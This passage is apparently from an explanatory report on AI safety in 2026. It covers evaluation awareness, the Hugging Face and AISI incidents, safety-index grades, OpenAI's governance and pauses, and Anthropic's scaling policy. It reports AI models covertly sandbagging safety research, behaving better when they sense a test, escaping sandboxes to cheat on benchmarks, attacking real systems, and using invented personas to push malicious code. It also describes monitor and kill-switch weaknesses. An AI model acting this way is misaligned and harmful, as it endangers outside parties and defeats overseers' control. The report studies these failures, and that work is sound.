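That pattern suggests a model that has learned to avoid work that looks dangerous, as safety research often does. A researcher who wants to build better monitors, for instance, may ask for help training a model to evade them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions from other researchers, several of whom favour this explanation. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which also fits. OpenAI found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives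 that never appeared in the written reasoning. Nate Soares, quoted in the same article, took the surprise as a sign that OpenAI doesn't know what is going on inside its models.

Soares has a point even if the explanation is innocent, because a developer can make a model worse by accident while trying to make it safer, and may not be able to explain afterwards how it happened. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. OpenAI found that one of its automated graders tended to favour covert withholding over either refusing or doing the work, but could not show that this caused the gap to grow.

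Two tests of the same OpenAI models can give opposite rankings. AISI tested whether the models would attack outside parties in a simulated environment when their task did not permit it. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. But in a test OpenAI built, a model faced a very hard or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

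These results needn't contradict each other, because the models faced different temptations in each test. In AISI's test, Astra attacked much less often when researchers told it that anything they had not listed was out of bounds. But a reader who saw only one test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model stays within its limits. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of the same kind of behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and failed to describe its actions accurately.

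### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of bad behaviour in tests may mean only that a model detects when it is being tested. Suppose one model misbehaves 20% of the time and never detects a test. Another misbehaves 30% of the time in ordinary use, but detects 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure rates of 20% and 6%, so the second model would look safer even though it misbehaves more in ordinary use.

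Newer models recognise tests more often, so the problem affects comparisons between generations as well as between companies. Anthropic's study of activity inside its models, cited in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Part of the drop from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests.

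A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how much telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Peralice gave two Claude models a task on which they often cheated, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. How much more honest the newer model appeared therefore depended on whether the test was mentioned, since it cheated about 60% as often as the older model without the line and about 13% as often with it. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

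Test awareness can also make models look worse. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attacker's trick.

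OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, which gives some support for comparing models by their scores. But the study used a small sample and OpenAI's own tool, so it can't show that a ranking of different developers' models would hold up in real use.

Training against a fault can also teach a model to recognise tests for it. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models more likely to remark that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not have been real. Transformer reported that when Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra, Apollo thought the model's awareness of being tested had made the results much less useful. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the successor,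 GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

Developers can instead monitor models in real use, but AISI's pre-release tests support Pachocki's warning that monitoring is becoming less reliable. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

### Agents that reached real systems

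In July 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked computer systems during tests, and those systems belonged to people unconnected to the tests. These incidents avoid one weakness of simulations because the systems were real, even if the models didn't always identify them as real.

The largest incident began with OpenAI's tests of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant the models to work without internet access, and many of them to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got online, shared information and entered OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained some private data. An internal research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds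 that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to an OpenAI system.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. On July 16, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19 and that the company publicly admitted responsibility on July 21. One OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was.

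The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The agents seldom gave up, and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Many already had the answer they needed but continued the break-in because they wrongly believed that the marking required more.

OpenAI thinks its training contributed. In a training run that fed into the main model, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and weaknesses, and the training process rewarded them for it. Separate agents also communicated more during that run. This made the danger greater than tests of a single agent would suggest, since hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. Some agents identified the group's behaviour as wrong and refused to join in. Another hesitated, then went ahead when a different agent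 told it to.

OpenAI had also left off protections it gives customers. In a later test, the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and software made the models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These were failures in OpenAI's practices, which a more careful company might have avoided with the same model.

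But Anthropic's models did similar things. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes how Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, accidentally gave Anthropic's models internet access during its evaluations. Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had attacked real organisations as a result. OpenAI then disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some OpenAI models, which had also attacked a real target during the same kind of task.

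AISI had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Between July 25 and 28, it ran 122 cybersecurity tests on seven models, with the developers' filters against dangerous requests switched off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of these tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook an unrelated software project for part of the test. It invented several people and used them to press a real developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

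Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations to look for its cause. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. But it also attacked in many situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found that the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but saw similar results in other developers' models. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to think nothing is real. That seems right, because an AI that harms people whenever it can convince itself they are imaginary is not safe to leave unsupervised.

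Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they had tested in this way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Until that is resolved, it is unclear how much Anthropic has fixed.

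AISI works to make AI safer and doesn't sell it, but it lost control of other companies' agents in much the same way that OpenAI lost control of its own, so good motives evidently don't replace good containment. Organisations can learn from these failures, though. On September 20, another OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline. This time a monitor flagged it after 15 minutes, and staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models.

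Tests before release can miss such problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored some access. A developer that released the model straight to the public would have discovered these failures through its customers' use.

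### Grades for developers' safety practices

Companies also differ in what they do to prevent failures and how openly they report them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades these practices in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

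The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how well they assess dangerous abilities, the harm their products do now, their safety frameworks, their plans for preventing AI from escaping control or causing extinction, their governance, and the information they share. The grades below come from its two-page summary.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
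|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
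| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies differ most in governance and information sharing, and least in existential safety, the area most relevant to superintelligence, where none got above a D+. So in the reviewers' opinion, even the top-ranked company's plans for superintelligence are only slightly better than those of the companies that failed.

Rankings can change within months. After the previous edition in December 2025, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's country explains little about its grade, since the three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French. According to the Future of Life Institute's full report, the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

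Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Competitive pressure would explain why four leading companies with quite different reputations did this.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the Index's scores do not certify how safely a particular model works in use. The scores combine technical testing with governance and openness. The expert reviewers could weigh the evidence as they thought right, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. Rewarding openness is reasonable, but it makes the scores a poor measure of danger, because a company that publishes a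 great deal will usually score better than a silent one with the same practices.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about a month before the break-ins. The two companies it ranked highest, OpenAI and Anthropic, were the ones whose agents then attacked outsiders' systems. This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because both companies had some of the most capable agents, tested them on dangerous tasks, and published the results. A company with weaker monitoring could have had a similar incident without noticing, or noticed it and not disclosed it.

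## OpenAI: a legal structure meant to protect safety

In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then one of the best-known AI laboratories, in 2014. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation.

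This was an early version of the case for backing a careful developer. But adding a developer can also increase the risk. In the simplest version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a third team that behaves like the other two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. By that logic, founding OpenAI could make the world safer only if OpenAI behaved differently from Google and kept doing so under pressure. Its leaders wrote several rules meant to ensure that it would.

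### The early rules

A nonprofit's board controlled all of OpenAI. A nonprofit has no shareholders to demand a return, so its directors can turn down profitable work that they think is dangerous. But it also can't raise money by selling shares, and by 2019 OpenAI wanted more computing power than donations would buy, so it set up a for-profit arm under the same board. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested billions but, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, got no direct say in OpenAI's governance.

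Capping investors' profits reduces the reward for being first, which should make racing less attractive. But a cap of 100 times their investment would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments ever made. Below that level, investors had the usual reasons to want OpenAI to move quickly.

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, addressed the race to build AGI more directly. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A rival that believed the promise could slow down near the end without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

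OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and it has a commercial reason to answer no to both. The promise also helps little when two developers are equally close to AGI, because neither can tell which of them should stop. OpenAI has never publicly invoked it, although Axios reported that by September 2026 the company's own leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent that month, a discussion among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about pausing development. Each company would give up much less by joining a general pause than OpenAI would by keeping its promise.

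OpenAI (2023) also described a check on releases, a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with Microsoft that had to approve either company's deployment of models above a certain level of capability. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this and then confirmed it. The check therefore failed on GPT-4, the first model it covered, though nobody has shown that the test did any harm.

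### The board dismisses its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so and gave almost no details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back after five days, and three of the four directors left the board. One of the three, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had already changed sides and supported Altman's return.

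Helen Toner, another of the four, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who also lost her seat, argued in The Economist in 2024 that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded instead that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required it.

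These accounts can be reconciled. The directors don't seem to have been trying to stop a particular dangerous project, so nobody knows whether they could have. But directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, and dismissing him was the strongest remedy they had. The dismissal failed within a week because the directors needed the staff's cooperation as well as legal authority. The staff could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft, a competitor with plenty of computing power, was ready to hire them. If they had left, mostly the same people would have built similar models there without a nonprofit overseeing them.

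### Safety staff leave

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and spread the work among other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

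Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists more changes over the following year. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who led safety, also left. Two heads of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, moved to other jobs inside the company. People change jobs for many reasons, and a researcher who moves to Anthropic can still make AI safer there. But no one outside OpenAI could enforce its promise of computing power, and the promise ended when the team it was made to was dissolved.

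In the same year, OpenAI strengthened one safeguard by making its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with the power to delay a model's release until it met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have owned part of this company but no longer controlled it. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could also cut a planned investment of $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

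Opponents, several of them former employees, replied that control of a company trying to build AGI was the nonprofit's most important asset and no payment could make up for losing it. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to block the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general negotiated further changes and let the revised plan go ahead that October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would prioritize safety. The revised plan removed the cap on profits, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares.

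The Foundation has considerable formal power. It alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or stop a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests on these questions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

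Some of these powers are weaker in practice. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* pointed out that the Foundation and the company had the same directors, except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sat only on the Foundation's board and led its safety committee. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to dismiss themselves. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the company's board. This was a modest remedy, since Kolter could be one of the two.

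A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal might count as an attempt, but its outcome tends to support the criticism.

The duty to consider only the mission also protects safety less than it seems to. It keeps directors from putting profit before safety, but they can still race for what they think are good reasons. If they sincerely believe that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, they can conclude that humanity is best off if OpenAI stays ahead, and that a long delay would betray the mission. Altman's 2015 argument about Google had the same form.

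### Two pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company stopped more of its work the following month.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
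| Trigger | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | A research model got limited internet access during training |
| Cost | Delays, and about 20% more computing for monitored work | The lost days, and the abandonment of the model involved |

OpenAI gave both reasons for the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second came from its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards before the release of a model whose abilities reach a "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Forlini reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point.

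The framework can't fully explain the pause, though. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On August 18 it described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by August 4, before that decision. OpenAI may already have seen early signs of Astra's abilities. But it had stopped some uses of its models immediately after the break-in, which suggests that the break-in mattered at least as much. This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's comment to reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

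OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The extra monitoring is a lasting expense. The delay to the largest planned training run was also a lasting expense, because the run stayed on hold after the two weeks were over.

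Before August, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. Staff who received the most serious kind of alert had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### The September escape

The model that reached the internet in September was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its searches failed, it tested its network restrictions and found a gap. It asked a public chatbot for the capital of France to check that the connection worked, then sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, and then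 most other work with its strongest models, until it had closed the gap and retested its defences. It also abandoned further training of that model, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The August procedures seem to have worked only in part. A monitor raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were then unsure whether it should have. They took two and a half hours to end the run, which was five times as long as the rules allowed if the alert was of the most serious kind.

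During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before resuming training. It reported no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not establish that no such route exists.

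OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the barriers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job that uses AI agents needs an approved safety case and an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number before producing more output. Cancelling the number stops the job within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops.

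This fixes the failure of the automatic stop but doesn't address indecision, because the 35 seconds begin only after a monitor or a person decides to halt the job. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* adds that the system can't prevent a model from trying something dangerous.

Outsiders have found other weaknesses. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several flaws found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

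### Who or what made OpenAI stop?

The incidents themselves best explain the pauses. Both pauses followed a real containment failure, and the wider one, in September, came directly after the model did what OpenAI's safety case had assumed it couldn't. A written assumption like that is easier to act on than a duty to humanity, because everyone can see when it proves false.

There is no public evidence that the Foundation ordered either pause. OpenAI's August statement mentions neither the Foundation nor its safety committee. Under the framework, the company's leaders decide whether to accept safety recommendations, while the committee oversees them. The committee may have pressed for a pause in private. The structure may also have helped indirectly, since directors who are barred from considering stockholders' interests on safety questions have less to fear from investors when they approve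 a delay. But the Foundation's clearest power is to block a release, and both incidents happened before release, during testing and training.

Staff probably had more influence. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other senior people had recently left. In 2023, staff defeated the board by threatening to walk out. A similar threat may have helped safety in 2026, so the effect of staff pressure depends on what staff want at the time.

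*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, and divided the team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that specialists in each danger reported to its head of safety.

Around the time training resumed, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI explained in their final call that Balesni talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing company secrets. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In 2024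 it had fired two other researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, over alleged leaks.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the three sent their open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committee, among others. That committee depends on employees to tell it what managers might leave out, so even a justified firing could do damage if it made others afraid to speak. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR was among the evaluators that signed agreements with the company in November.

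*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026) describes a letter in which 15 states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that the work was safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that he thought AI companies' calls for caution were meant partly to win over investors. A pause that reassures investors may cost a company less than it appears to, but OpenAI would have had little reason to spend so much on repairs if it had wanted only publicity.

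Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but it had the more cautious reputation, so anyone predicting from reputation which company would pause first would probably have guessed wrong. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign.

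On November 16, a little over a year after agreeing not to oppose the restructuring, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and called it one of 80 known incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. OpenAI has a point, but the laws Bonta is using apply to any company that does business in California, whereas the promises of 2025 bind only OpenAI.

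The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and some work continued throughout. Greenblatt's plan for a leading company that takes safety seriously assumes the company can spend two to nine months on safety. If OpenAI stopped for that long, it could lose customers, investors and staff to rivals. The Foundation's directors have not yet had to decide whether they would accept that.

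## Anthropic: a safety-focused developer at the front of the race

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that gave safety a clearer priority. Six years earlier, OpenAI's founders had set out to be a more careful rival to Google. Anthropic now builds some of the world's most capable models, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put its market value at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The company has also been one of the loudest in warning that AI could bring catastrophe.

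### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Dario Amodei, one of the founders and now the chief executive, calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The argument for it has three premises:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
- A developer at the frontier can study the most capable models and has more influence over other companies and governments.
- Rivals copy a leading company's safety practices.

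For the strategy to work, Anthropic also has to stay careful when the race gets close, and the good it does has to outweigh any harm it causes by adding to the race.

The argument that someone else will build powerful AI anyway is strong when applied to a single company. Amodei wrote in November that America's AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic had closed that day, progress at the frontier might have been delayed by a few months. But every leading company can make the same argument, and each cites the others as part of its reason for continuing. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, objects that the industry treats its own plans as inevitable although people are still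 free to reject them. His objection holds for everyone acting together, but it doesn't help one company decide what to do alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument that safety researchers need frontier models to study, but a weaker argument that they need to build them. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute have learned a good deal about models that other organisations trained, though they depend on the developers for access and can't easily rerun a company's training to find out what caused a fault.

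The evidence on Anthropic's political influence is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks, and that it argued for a stronger version. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, alleges that Anthropic has tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Both could be true, since a company can support one bill and oppose another, or support a bill but oppose some of its clauses. At the federal level, Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that safety had yet to gain much traction and that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

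### Which practices have spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had frameworks by March 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and that the idea had shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some companies also copied Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI would do so too (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). OpenAI's agreements with evaluators followed in November, although Mowshowitz thought they fell short of the promise.

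Good safety practices do spread, but those that cost a company sales seem to spread less well than inexpensive ones, such as publishing a safety framework. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser filters. He also believes Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control.

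Companies can also follow each other in weakening safety commitments. Williams and Freund worried in March that other companies would use a weaker Anthropic policy as an excuse to weaken their own. By the summer, the top four companies in the AI Safety Index, including Anthropic, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, though that doesn't establish who followed whom.

### The promise to pause

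The Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promised to protect the model with stricter safeguards and to pause development and deployment if those weren't ready. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level and activated the third in May 2025.

Anthropic's version history (2026) and Williams and Freund's analysis show how the policy changed.

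| Version | In force from | Main changes relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception: Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for greatly speeding up AI progress |
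| 2.2 | May 2025 | Third-level security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The trust that oversees Anthropic can ask for outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

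The promise was therefore never quite as firm as it looked. Williams and Freund point out that many people thought it was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The 2024 exception did at least require Anthropic, if it relaxed its safeguards, to press the American government for regulation.

Anthropic said it dropped the promise because, if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". This applies the logic of the race models to Anthropic's own position. It also follows from the case for a careful developer, because if such a company does good mainly by being at the frontier, a precaution that makes it lose that position looks like a mistake.

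There were practical reasons too. Anthropic could no longer tell whether a model had crossed some of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them didn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place. RAND, a research institute, has described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

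The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to be confident that its models could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new version dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could double the pace of AI progress. The capability was hard to measure, but dropping the lower threshold just as its models approached it was also convenient for Anthropic.

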